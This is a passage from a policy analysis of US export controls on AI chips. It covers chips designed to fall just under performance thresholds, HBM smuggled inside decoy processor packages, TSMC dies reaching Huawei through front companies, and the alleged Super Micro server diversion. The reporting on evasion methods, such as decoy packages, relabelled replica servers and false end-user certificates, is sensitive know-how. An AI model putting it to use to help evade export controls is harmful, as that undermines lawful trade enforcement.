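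Some of these products will soon come under the controls even if BIS leaves the rules unchanged. TPP rose by about a third from the RTX 4090 Laptop to the RTX 5090 Laptop. Another rise of that size would bring the next model to about 4,850, above the limit of 4,800, and its maker would have to start notifying BIS about laptops for China. The robot computer is already at 86 per cent of the limit. BIS will have to either raise the limit or accept that a control on AI servers is turning into a control on expensive consumer goods.

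### What the computing power is good for

Licensing all of these products is justified only if they contain computing power that is useful for AI, and a restricted buyer could collect enough of them and either connect them or take out the chips. The computing power gained this way would also have to matter to China's AI or military programmes, and the benefit of preventing that gain would have to exceed the burden of licensing on everybody else.

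The computing power in these devices is useful for running models that somebody else has trained. This mainly requires holding the model's weights in memory and reading through them quickly. With each weight stored in 4 bits, a model with 32 billion weights takes up about 16 GB, which fits in the gaming laptop's graphics memory. The laptop can read that memory at 896 GB a second, or 56 times through the whole model, so it can produce at most 56 word fragments a second. The DGX Spark can hold models several times larger but reads its memory at less than a third of that speed.

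Larger models can be spread over several laptops. DeepSeek's R1, an open model from 2025 with 671 billion weights, would need about 15 laptops with each weight stored in 4 bits. Each laptop would pass only about 14 kilobytes to the next for each word fragment, which an ordinary network cable can carry in a fraction of a millisecond.

Training a model takes much more memory than running one. The usual methods need around 16 bytes per weight, because the machine also stores corrections and running averages. At that rate, a 24 GB laptop can train a model of about 1.5 billion weights on its own, which is tiny by current standards. Nvidia also limits its gaming chips to half speed in the mode that most training uses, 16-bit multiplication with 32-bit sums. TPP does not account for this limit, so it overstates these chips' value for training by about a factor of two, even before considering how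 well they can be connected to each other.

### Seventy-nine laptops and one server

Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a server with eight of them has 288,000. To match that in raw operations, a buyer would need

288,000 ÷ 3,650 ≈ 79 top gaming laptops, or 288,000 ÷ 960 = 300 ordinary AI PCs.

| | One server with eight B200s | 79 gaming laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the AI chips | 1,440 GB in 8 parts | 1,896 GB in 79 parts |
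| Maximum power | about 14 kW | about 12 kW for the graphics chips alone |
| Approximate price | $500,000 | $316,000 at $4,000 each |
| Speed of each chip's link to the others | 900 GB a second each way | about 0.3 GB a second through a typical network port |

The main obstacle to clustering laptops is the links between them. Critics of the clustering argument often bring up memory and electricity, but the laptops have more total memory than the server, and their somewhat higher power bill would not be prohibitive.

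At 2 bytes each, the weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 GB. A B200 can send that much data to neighbouring chips in about 0.16 seconds, while a laptop needs about seven and a half minutes. Common ways of splitting such a model across chips for training require each chip to receive most of the weights at least twice per step, and a training run has many thousands of steps. The fastest laptop ports, at 80 gigabits a second, would cut the laptop's transfer time to 14 seconds, but they are meant for connecting a few nearby devices.

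People will buy laptops by the rack for work that doesn't depend on the links between machines. Photographs from China in early 2021 showed racks of new gaming laptops mining Ether, which each machine could do without exchanging much data with the others. Running AI models for many separate users also suits laptops fairly well.

Researchers have been reducing the amount of data that chips must exchange during training. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models on eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than in the standard method, with similar results. Each group still had to hold a complete copy of the model, and a large model does not fit on a 24 GB laptop. In *Protocol Models* (2025), Sameera Ramasinghe and colleagues split the model itself across low-end graphics chips and compressed the data passed between them, so that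 connections of 80 megabits a second were enough to train models with billions of weights. Slow connections are therefore less of an obstacle than they were in 2022. Training the largest models this way would still mean coordinating thousands of machines that fail, overheat and run at different speeds.

### Gaming cards turned into AI accelerators

Desktop gaming cards are a better source of computing power than laptops, and Chinese workshops have adapted them for AI. In November 2023, just as the new controls took effect, Wccftech and other hardware news sites reported that factories in China were moving the processors and memory from RTX 4090 gaming cards to new circuit boards. The original card's cooler is so thick that few cards fit in one machine. The converted cards were slimmer and blew hot air out of the back, so they could sit side by side in a server. Later versions had 48 GB of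 memory, twice the original. Gamers Nexus, an American hardware channel, filmed one of these workshops for a 2025 documentary on the trade in Nvidia chips.

This is good evidence that buyers will strip products for their chips when it is worth the money, but weaker evidence for extending the controls, because the RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300, was already above the limit. Its conversion shows a problem with enforcing the existing rule. After October 2023 Nvidia sold China a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, whose TPP of about 4,700 put it just inside the exemption. Workshops have converted that card too, which gives advocates of wider controls a stronger argument.

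A converted card lacks the fast chip-to-chip connection that gives a data-centre chip much of its value. Nvidia dropped this connection from gaming cards with the 4090's generation, so the cards communicate through the server's ordinary slots at about 32 GB a second in each direction, compared with 450 for the H100. This is still much faster than the laptops' connection. A rack of converted cards can run models for customers and fine-tune existing ones, but it would be a poor choice for training a leading model. The main buyers are probably small companies and universities.

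### Whether the total would matter

The data-centre control begins at 12 million TPP, which roughly indicates how much computing power worries BIS. About 3,300 top gaming laptops, costing some $13 million, would reach that total. A large company could order that many without needing an export licence.

However, a count of exempt computing power is only meaningful for machines that one buyer can gather in one place. Chinese buyers take about 40 million personal computers a year. If every one had a processor with a TPP of 960, together they would have as much computing power as about 2.4 million H100s, which is more than all but a handful of companies own. Nobody could train a model on them, because they are in homes and offices and their owners are using them for other things.

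Chinese companies also have better options than laptops. BIS now reviews applications for the H200 case by case, and one H200 has 141 GB of memory and more raw computing power than four gaming laptops. Huawei sells its own Ascend 910C in China, with a TPP of roughly 12,500, though BIS guidance from May 2025 warned that using this chip without BIS's permission, even inside China, risks violating the EAR, because its production probably violated them. A company that can get either chip in quantity has little reason to buy laptops. The case for controlling exempt products is therefore weak at present for training, and somewhat better for running models. It would get stronger as BIS closed other routes, including smuggling and rented computing, because exempt products would become more attractive.

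### Who would bear the cost

Most of the world's laptops are made in China. Factories there import the graphics chips as parts and export finished machines worldwide. A licence requirement on finished laptops sent to China would miss most of this trade, because the chips enter the country before they are put in laptops. BIS would have to control the consumer chips themselves, and the first to apply for licences would be the factories that supply American shops. BIS could presumably write a licence exception for laptops similar to its existing one for manufacturing advanced computing products, which the November rule kept. It would then have to rely on the factories to report which machines stayed in China.

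China makes more cars and robots than any other country and exports many of them, so it imports the computer modules rather than the finished machines. A control on finished cars would mainly affect vehicles leaving China. Chinese carmakers are also replacing the imported part. Nio and Xpeng have both designed their own driving chips, although they depend on foreign factories to make the most advanced ones.

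American sellers would lose sales outside China too if foreign customers came to associate American chips with paperwork. One commenter on the 2022 controls warned that a unilateral approach that stopped companies "from selling consumer technologies worldwide" would alienate allies. BIS told another commenter that the rule targeted "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations need and China does not make. By that standard, an H100 should be controlled but a thin laptop clearly should not. If laptops were controlled, inspectors who struggle to track thousands of servers would have to track millions of computers.

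Requiring licences for gaming laptops would also be inconsistent with allowing case-by-case sales of the H200, a chip four times as powerful. Advocates of wider control could answer that H200 licences come with testing, volume limits and promises about users, while laptop sales have none of these. That is a fair reply, but a smaller remedy than licensing every device could address it. BIS could extend NAC's notification requirement to bulk orders of the strongest exempt products. It would then learn of orders like the one for 3,300 laptops, and a student buying one machine would be unaffected.

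### Huawei's Intel laptop

In April 2024 Huawei launched the MateBook X Pro, which it called its first AI laptop, with an Intel Core Ultra 9 processor. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and Republican members of Congress demanded to know why an American company was still supplying it. The Trump administration had granted Intel a licence in 2020 to sell Huawei laptop processors. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Intel shipped the chips under that licence and that the newer restrictions on AI chips did not cover them.

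The processor was far below the limits. Intel gives a combined speed of 34 trillion 8-bit operations per second for that generation, which is a TPP of 272, less than 6 per cent of the 4,800 threshold. It would take 58 of these laptops to equal one H100 in raw operations.

In May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked some of the licences to sell to Huawei, including Intel's, and Intel told investors to expect lower revenue that quarter. The department didn't have to change the definition of an AI chip, because Entity List restrictions depend on the buyer. The dispute drew publicity because of the "AI" label, but the objection was to Huawei. Intel lost a customer, but Huawei stayed in the laptop business and within about a year was selling laptops with its own processor.

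### When one device is enough

Some weapons need only one small computer, so the arithmetic about clusters doesn't apply to them. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can pick out targets by itself, contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. The fastest Orin modules have a TPP of about 1,100, and the popular mid-sized one had about 400 at launch. The model a drone needs to recognise a vehicle in video can be thousands of times smaller than a chatbot.

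The difficulties with memory and links do not arise in this use, and computing power that would be trivial in a data centre can change what a weapon does. But a threshold low enough to cover the module would also cover many other products. The AI unit in Apple's A17 Pro phone chip performs 35 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 280 if Apple is counting 8-bit operations. A limit of 400 would narrowly exclude phones with that chip but cover nearly every new laptop.

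One commenter told BIS that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, which the controls could hardly affect. BIS agreed that some do, but said advanced chips are critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons. That argument supports controls on large amounts of computing power. For small modules, the existing restrictions on military users and uses fit better in principle, because they apply to drone makers but not to phone buyers. However, they depend on the exporter knowing who the final buyer is, and a single module is easy to resell.

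### Chips from dishwashers

The United States has come close to controlling all exports to Russia of devices that contain chips. In May 2022 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told senators that Ukrainians had found chips from dishwashers and refrigerators in captured Russian military equipment. BIS added household appliances to its Russia controls in early 2023. In May 2023 it extended the controls to three entire chapters of the tariff schedule, which cover practically all machinery, electronics and instruments. It still kept an exception for phones, personal computers and similar devices for private individuals.

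It is uncertain how often anyone took chips out of appliances. For *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), James Byrne and colleagues at RUSI, a London defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 different foreign components, most of them from American companies. Many were common parts that electronics distributors sell by the thousand. Buying such a part through a trading company in a third country is usually simpler than removing it from an appliance.

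The controls had modest results. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), from the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated that Russia's imports of the goods most important for weapons were only about 10 per cent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found a larger effect on prices. Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by 87 per cent for Russian buyers and by 9 per cent for everyone else. Neither estimate isolates the effect of the rules on appliances, and those rules quite possibly contributed almost nothing.

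Russia was in some ways an easier target than China would be, because more than 30 governments imposed similar controls and the rest of the world doesn't rely on Russian consumer electronics. But controls are better suited to AI training than to missile production, because training takes thousands of expensive chips and a missile takes a few cheap ones. If licences for consumer devices nearly doubled the price of a gaming laptop in China, as the controls on Russia did for many goods, a company training large models would have one more reason to avoid laptops, but a drone maker that needs one module per aircraft would probably pay the higher price.

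## Packages and designs that fall below a threshold

Some products, unlike the gaming laptop, are designed around the export rules. Nvidia has repeatedly built chips for China that fall just under the limits, described them accurately and sold them lawfully. Smugglers have reportedly gone further, combining unwanted processors with sought-after memory in packages whose declared function is a pretence. Front companies have ordered real AI chips from a factory on behalf of a customer the factory is not allowed to serve.

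Only Nvidia's chips relied on a gap in the limits, though people call all of these methods loopholes. Using a decoy package or a front company means lying about the product or the buyer, which BIS cannot fix just by changing a threshold.

### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100, met both limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and links that carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400. In 2023 it did the same to the H100, whose links carry 900, and called the result the H800.

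Neither chip lost any of the speed that TPP measures. The H800 had more than three times the TPP limit and stayed outside 3A090 only because of its slower links. The experience of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that slower links don't ruin a chip for training large models, work that thousands of chips have to share, so link speed was probably a poor place to draw the line. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a leading model on 2,048 H800s, with 20 of the 132 processing cores on each chip set aside to manage data traffic. That is 15 per cent of the cores, but engineers using H100s also set some aside for this job, so DeepSeek probably lost less than 15 per cent to the slower links.

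BIS had recognized the problem a year before DeepSeek published. In a later explanation of its October 2023 rule, BIS wrote that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Once BIS dropped the link test, the TPP limit of 4,800 alone was enough to cover the A800 and H800. BIS also based the new density limit on the A100, setting it at 5.92, just below that chip's density of 6.04 (4,992 ÷ 826).

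### The H20

BIS expected companies to design to the new limits too. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "grey zone" beneath the main limits, where exporters would have to notify BIS before shipping chips that respected the letter of the rule but not its intention. This is the band in 3A090.b. By November 2023 Nvidia had three chips for China that fell below the band as well:

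| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limit it narrowly avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The density test made the H20 an expensive way to comply, because each one took up about as much factory capacity as an H100. A smaller piece of the H100 would have had the same performance density as the whole chip, so Nvidia kept the full-sized die and cut its TPP to 15 per cent of the H100's.

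Neither TPP nor density measures memory. The H20 has 96 GB of memory and reads it at 4,000 GB a second, while the H100 has 80 GB and reads it at 3,350 GB a second. The speed of running a trained model for one user depends mostly on how fast the chip can read the weights, so an H20 can produce text for that user about a fifth faster than an H100. With many users at once, arithmetic speed matters more, and the H100 is much faster. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Nvidia to ship more than a million H20s in 2024. A million H20s have about the same total TPP as 150,000 H100s, but more memory than a million H100s.

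In December 2023 Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that it still enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not restrict Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, under the next administration, when it told the company that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

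This closed the gap without amending 3A090, because BIS can impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly. A notice is quicker than a new rule, but it leaves companies that didn't receive one unsure where the limit is, and a company that has kept to the published figures can still be told it needs a licence. Later in 2025 the government agreed to license the H20 after all.

The January 2026 policy on the H200 set limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X, which was already on sale, falls under both limits, with a TPP that National Law Review puts at 20,919 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. It seems that officials set the limits to fit existing chips, and that chip makers then design new ones to comply.

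### Gaming cards for China

The consumer exemption covers gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia had already designed the RTX 4090 D to stay under this limit. When it launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025, it also made a 5090 D for China, advertised at 2,375 trillion sparse 4-bit operations a second. Converted to the dense speed, that is a TPP of 4,750, one per cent below the limit.

The 5090 D has as many graphics cores as the 5090 and runs games about as fast, so Chinese gamers lose almost nothing. Nvidia reduced only the AI arithmetic, by 29 per cent. This is about as well targeted as a numerical limit can be, but a workshop that converts the card for AI still gets most of the original's AI performance. A second version, released in August 2025, has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 and a quarter less memory bandwidth. The memory cuts probably do more than the arithmetic cut to hinder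 people who want to run large models.

### Memory joined to a decoy processor

Chinese companies can design AI processors but have depended on South Korea for the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) those processors use. Teardowns of Huawei's Ascend 910C have found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS began controlling HBM in December 2024 because advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. A stack of HBM3E, a recent generation, delivers about 1,200 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimetres. That is about 10 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, five times the control's limit of 2.

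The limit applies only to memory shipped on its own. When memory shares a package with a processor, the exporter classifies the package by the processor's performance. BIS had a good reason to exclude packaged memory, because most large AI chips have HBM in the package and controlling that memory too would have overridden every limit BIS had set for processors. The H20, for example, would have needed a licence from December 2024 because of its memory alone.

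The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, from November 2026, describes a technique that relies on this exclusion and has begun to spread among smugglers. According to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, which summarises the story, a man with a background in the South Korean chip industry runs an ostensibly ordinary chip design firm. Its processors are reportedly too weak for any data centre to want, but they give the firm a reason to order the best HBM in volume. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia combine the memory and processor in one package, which is shipped to Hong Kong declared as a processor. Workshops in mainland China then remove the memory, discard the processor and sell each memory stack for about $4,000.

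The account rests on The Information's sources, and no court has tested it. SemiAnalysis made a similar allegation in April 2025. It reported that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's distributor of HBM in Greater China, was supplying an older generation of the memory to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese design company. Faraday then had the memory packaged with a cheap processor and sent to China, according to the report. Faraday denied breaking any export rule, said it had no ties to Huawei, and maintained that nobody could recover the memory from such a package. By September 2025 SemiAnalysis believed the trade had stopped. If The Information is right, the trade has resumed through other companies and with better memory.

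The packages may matter less than the delay before the rule took effect. BIS announced the HBM control on 2 December 2024 but did not require compliance until 31 December. TechRadar reports that SemiAnalysis estimated China had accumulated about 13 million stacks by September 2025, including about 7 million that came from Samsung in the month before compliance was required. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that month's lawful deliveries would have been enough for about 875,000 of these chips. At $4,000 a stack, smugglers would have to sell $28 billion worth to match those deliveries, though their stacks would be considerably faster.

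### The "dominant function" condition

The exclusion applies only where "the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing", so memory attached to a chip that merely controls it stays under 3A090.c. TechRadar argues that a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory can hardly meet this condition, which seems right. If the exclusion does not apply, the memory needed a licence for export to Hong Kong, which counts as China under the EAR. The packages would then be misclassified goods, unlike the A800, which was a lawful export.

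An exporter could argue that processing is the only function such a package can have, because memory does nothing by itself. This argument is weak if the processor has no buyers, but inspecting the shipment would not show whether it has any. Every figure on the data sheet could be accurate, and an independent laboratory of the kind BIS requires for H200 sales would confirm that the package's TPP is low. The evidence of purpose is whether any computer maker uses the processor, whether anyone has written software for it, and whether the design firm buys far more memory than its processor sales could explain. Memory makers and packaging companies can see some of this evidence if they look.

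BIS could try to replace the condition with a number, such as a maximum ratio of memory bandwidth to TPP. The H100 has about 0.2 gigabytes a second for each point of TPP, and the H20 has about 1.7. A server processor with a TPP of 100 and two stacks of HBM3E would have 24. With a limit of 5, for example, BIS could quickly distinguish the decoy from the AI chips without investigating anyone's intentions.

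A ratio threshold would also catch legitimate products. Broadcom's Jericho2, a chip for internet routers, uses HBM to hold queued data packets. It does very little of the arithmetic that TPP counts, so its ratio would be very high, even though its dominant function is clearly processing network traffic. Smugglers could presumably avoid the threshold by choosing a somewhat better processor, just as Nvidia responded to each new limit. The existing condition handles both cases correctly in principle, but only after somebody has investigated. Because each package may contain several thousand dollars' worth of memory, it is probably best to use a threshold to decide which packages to investigate, and then a function test to decide whether they are controlled.

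### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

TSMC has needed a US licence to make nearly any chip for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die in one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors. The die matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-hardware company Bitmain, so TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

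Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies for Huawei's front companies. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND estimated nearly three million. Each 910C contains two such dies, so even the lower figure would be enough for about a million 910Cs, before losses in packaging. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

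A performance limit alone could not have prevented this, because the limits already covered chips of this class and the restriction on Huawei depends on the buyer. TSMC lacked a reliable way to learn what the die would become and who would end up with it. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, and BIS found that the foundry's contracts may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file. Even with the file, performance is difficult to work out. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product, and the customer can combine dies into something more powerful than it described.

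BIS had given foundries a warning sign in 2023. They were to investigate any order for a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. This was again close to the A100, which has 54 billion. It gave a foundry no help with smaller designs, and BIS later concluded that a chip with fewer than 50 billion could exceed the 3A090 limits. Huawei's original Ascend 910 shows how. Its main die measured 456 square millimetres, and TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into each, so it would have had roughly

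456 × 0.091 billion ≈ 41 billion transistors.

### The foundry presumption

In January 2025 BIS stopped relying on warning signs and began requiring foundries and packaging companies, under the foundry due diligence rule, to presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The presumption covers phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips. The customer's word is no longer enough. Unless the company can overcome the presumption, it must treat the chip as an AI chip and apply for any licence that would require.

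BIS based the presumption on things a foundry can check. The foundry knows which process it used, and it can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the process's transistor density by the area of the die. The original rule provided three ways out:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorized".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
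- A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

For products without HBM, the 30 billion limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS allowed no increase for products with HBM, which AI chips generally need. By the calculation above, the Ascend 910's die would have been well over the limit, and Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have become an approved or authorized designer, so TSMC would have had to apply for a licence.

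The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple, Broadcom, MediaTek and Tesla. Authorized designers have had less vetting than approved ones. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be in a D:5 country or Macau. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. The vetting form includes questions about whether a freight company is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

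Designers were originally due to lose authorized status after 13 April 2026 unless they applied for approval, and applicants would have kept it for only 180 days. A few days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

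### The narrowing in November 2026

Under the transistor limit, a front company could order dies with fewer than 30 billion transistors and link them together afterwards, a workaround that the density test had been meant to stop in 2023. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean trade newspaper *Electronic Times*, 이 (2026) attributes the November 2026 change to fears that Chinese investors would set up disguised companies in Southeast Asia, split AI chips into pieces below the limit and have Taiwanese or South Korean foundries make them.

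Under the November rule, some designers cannot use either attestation route, whatever the transistor count. According to National Law Review, these are designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five countries that BIS added in the same rule. Such a designer has to be approved or authorized to overcome the presumption. Without that status, its 3A090.a chips need a licence even for an unrestricted country.

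This catches a front company in Malaysia even if its paperwork is perfect, because what the company says about the chip no longer matters. But a front company in Germany with a hidden Chinese owner could still present itself as an authorized designer if the foundry and BIS missed the connection. This should become harder when automatic authorized status ends on 31 December, because every such company will then have to apply to BIS and disclose its ownership. BIS postponed that date, which kept the easier route open for more than eight extra months.

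### Who bears the cost

Part of the burden falls on phone chips. In 2025 the Chinese company Xiaomi launched the XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process. It has 19 billion transistors, few enough that under the January 2025 rule TSMC could ship it without a licence if an approved packaging company attested to the count. Xiaomi can no longer use that route because of its Chinese parentage, and it cannot become an approved designer. The chip therefore appears to need a licence as though it were an AI chip, although nobody would put it in a data centre. BIS may be willing to grant one. But the transistor limit used to exempt phone chips automatically, and Chinese designers now need an official to decide.

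Small designers elsewhere have a similar problem. 이 reports that these designers were the main users of the attestation routes because they had not obtained approved status. The six South Korean companies among the 24 approved packaging companies could lose some of this business. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, who cannot get authorized status either.

Established companies can also get approval more easily. The factors BIS considers include a long history of buying advanced chips and a record of compliance with export controls, neither of which a start-up has. In its comments on the January rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) noted that about 70 per cent of the American industry's revenue comes from customers abroad, and asked the Commerce Department for a comprehensive evaluation of its export control policy. Most of the association's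 largest members, however, are on the approved list, which gives them an advantage over newcomers.

Approving a designer also does not establish who its customer is. Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell, all on the first list, design custom chips for other companies, and BIS still depends on them to notice if a client is dishonest. But these designers have a lot to lose, whereas TSMC had only Sophgo's word to rely on.

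The density limit burdens a different group, the makers of small, efficient data-centre chips. At the H100's density of 19.4, a chip reaches a TPP of 1,600 with only 82 square millimetres of silicon, less than the 109 in the XRING O1, a phone processor. A data-centre chip of that size can fall under 3A090.a even if its maker intends it for converting video or filtering spam. These makers will run into the limit more often as manufacturing improves, while a large, inefficient chip of the same speed can stay outside it.

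BIS could also apply its presumption for foundries to decoy packages. A packaging company would have to presume that HBM joined to a very weak processor is a shipment of memory, unless an approved designer had designed the processor. Broadcom and Cisco, which both make router chips with HBM, are already on the approved list, so the rule would not affect most router chips. A start-up making an unusual processor with HBM would have to show that somebody wants to buy it.

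## How servers are rerouted to China

In most of the AI chip cases that American prosecutors have brought, someone bought standard Nvidia hardware from an established supplier, promised to keep it in the United States or in a country such as Malaysia or Thailand, and then sent it to China or tried to. This method doesn't require a decoy processor or a specially designed chip.

### Lawful transit and illegal diversion

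Transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate country, is lawful. Traders route electronics through Singapore or Kuala Lumpur because flights are frequent and free trade zones let them store and redirect goods without paying local duties. Under section 734.13 of the EAR, an item that only passes through a country counts as an export to its final destination. A server flown from Los Angeles to Frankfurt by way of Singapore is therefore treated as an export to Germany, which usually requires no licence.

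A stopover in a third country becomes part of a violation when the servers' real destination requires a licence and nobody has one. This is called diversion, and it usually depends on a false statement. One kind is misdeclaration, which is a false description of the goods, their value or their destination on shipping or customs papers. Another is false end-user certification, in which the buyer signs a statement that it will use the servers itself, or that they will not go to China, knowing this is untrue.

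If a Malaysian buyer secretly sends an American company's servers on to China, the buyer has made an unlicensed reexport, but the American company may have done nothing wrong. Section 764.2(g) of the EAR also prohibits false statements to the government in connection with an export, including statements that reach the government through another company, so a false certificate from the buyer can be a separate offence.

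### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men who had worked with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The US Department of Justice's accompanying press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, gives the prosecutors' account.

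According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. Each of these steps would have been lawful if Company-1 had been the real user. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics company repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

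The paperwork had to satisfy Super Micro's own compliance staff, who approved sales. As the orders grew, the staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang is accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

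Prosecutors say the real servers were gone before auditors arrived, and that the defendants had filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Super Micro's auditors visited one of these warehouses in August 2025. Some of the replicas were allegedly used again in December, when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Before that visit, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas and their boxes.

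### What prosecutors allege and what a court has found

Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers, all assembled in the United States, were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The true total is probably higher, since the scheme allegedly ran for much longer, but prosecutors do not give one in the press release. The $2.5 billion figure usually cited in headlines about the case is roughly what Company-1 allegedly paid Super Micro for servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors have not said that all of those servers went to China.

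It does not give a number of servers either. The head of the FBI's New York office spoke of "hundreds", which is hard to reconcile with thousands of replicas. At $500,000 for a server with eight B200s, $510 million would buy about 1,000 servers. At about $281,000, the price a buyer in another case paid for an H100 server, it would buy about 1,800. Either way, the shipment would have the computing power of between 14,000 and 19,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all smuggling to China through 2025, so this shipment would be 2 or 3 per cent of that total.

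The AI Diffusion Rule may explain the timing. It would have required licences for much of Southeast Asia, and companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Anyone using a buyer there had a reason to ship before that date.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, covering conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea establishes only his own guilt, and no trial has tested the dollar figures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial was due to start in November 2026, but the court postponed it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that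 a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The company called the alleged conduct "a contravention of the company's policies and compliance controls" in a statement quoted in iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*. It put the two employees on leave, ended its relationship with Sun, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Its independent directors have opened an investigation, which also covers the wider compliance programme. Shareholders suing the company allege that a former executive must have known about the sales to China. Super Micro denies that she decided which customers got Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders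 over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew*.

Regardless of who knew, Company-1 was hard to overlook. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) puts its purchases at one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. A company has good reason to visit a customer that large, but just as much reason to avoid losing it.

### An order that two companies stopped

A week after the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors in Georgia announced charges against Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, over a server order that never shipped. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not destined for China, and in January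 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards them.

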